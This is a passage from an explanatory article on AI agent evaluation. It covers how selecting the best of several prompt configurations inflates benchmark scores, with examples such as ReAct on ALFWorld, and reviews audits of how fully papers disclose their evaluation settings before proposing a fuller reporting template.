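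If the configurations truly differ, the winner is more likely to be a good one, and luck explains less of its lead. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the true scores and *e* that of the independent errors. In the model that Hu and Tang use, the expected overstatement for the best of *K* is

κ_K × e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ_K is 1.03 for four configurations and 1.77 for sixteen. With *s* = 0, this gives the five points from the first example. If the true differences are as large as the errors (*s* = *e* = 4.9), it falls to 3.6 points. The winner would then appear to be 7.1 points better than the average configuration, and half of that lead would be real.

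ReAct's well-known score of 71% on ALFWorld came from the best of six prompts, and the average over the six was 57%. With 134 games, chance alone would put the best of six about 5 points above the average, even if the errors were independent, so most of the 14-point gap probably reflects real differences between the prompts. But the prompts differed only in the choice and order of their demonstrations, and a user would have had no obvious way to pick the best one in advance, so 57% is the better estimate of what an ordinary user would get. The paper also reported the best of six for the acting-only prompt, which makes its comparison of the two methods fairer than the headline score.

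In their study of prompt tuning, Zhang and colleagues measured how much selecting the highest-scoring candidate inflates the reported score, using eleven open models and exam questions in mathematics and law. The highest score among the tuned candidates was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Not all of this gap is due to luck, because the reference gives almost equal weight to candidates whose scores differ by a few points and so also penalises a real advantage of the best candidate. When the researchers instead chose a candidate on one part of the questions and scored it on the rest, the reported score was 0.2 to 1.8 points lower than the highest score on the full set. This difference better indicates how much selection inflated the result, although choosing on fewer questions also leads to slightly worse choices.

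An error of one or two points can still reverse a conclusion if the true effect is small. When tuning used random search, the highest score correctly indicated whether tuning had helped in only 36 of 88 cases, judged by the same reference.

A safety tester can still pick the best configuration, since a determined user would also try several and keep the one that worked best. But that user's results on new tasks would reflect the configuration's true performance, without the luck that helped it score highest. The tester should therefore choose a configuration on practice tasks and then run it on new ones, as UK AISI's protocol also implies. If no spare tasks are available, readers learn more from the scores of all configurations and their average than from the best score alone.

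### What a report should disclose

Readers can correct for these biases only if they know how the evaluator produced the score, and many papers don't report this. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract the settings from the full text of about 4,760 papers.

| Setting | Papers that disclose it, where it applies |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
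| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All applicable configuration settings | 1.2% |

Full disclosure rose from 0.6% of papers in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. About half of the papers with full text are medical, and most of them test models on questions, so the figures may not hold for research on agents.

A smaller audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), did look at agents. It began with two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The scaffolds differed, but after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite. They then scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older question sets on what they disclosed about the benchmark, harness, inference settings, cost and causes of failure.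 On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. No agent paper reported the tokens or money its runs used, and none fully specified its harness.

One person did the scoring, and two of the agent papers' scores came from an abstract and a code repository. The harness standard was also strict, since full marks required a fixed identifier for the exact software environment. Seven of the eight agent papers described their harness in part.

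A report could meet most of this audit's requirements and still omit key details about examples and reflection. The template that Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose records a hash of the system prompt, a code that shows whether two prompts are identical but not whether either contains a solved task. It has a field for the number of passes per task but none for the signal that triggers a retry. The following list adds these items, with invented entries for a coding agent.

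| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What the score estimates | Performance as deployed |
| Model | Exact version, high reasoning effort, date of the runs |
| Demonstrations | One, handwritten, from a project outside the test set; full text attached |
| Reflection turns | One check message before submission; full text attached |
| Success signal | None available to the agent before final scoring |
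| Budget | Limit of 2 million tokens per task; median use 0.6 million; 4% of runs reached the limit |
| Selection | Four prompts tried on 50 practice tasks; all four scores attached |
| Repairs | Parser corrected after the practice runs; no test tasks rerun |
| Result | 41% of 300 test tasks, 95% interval from 35% to 47% |

METR would add a written reason for every test run that fell short of the best possible result, and a declaration that the evaluators know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Another team can then test the declaration by trying to do better. Much of the other information takes little work to report once the scaffold records it automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added about 30 lines of code to each of two open-source agents to save the settings, token counts and failure types at the end of every run.
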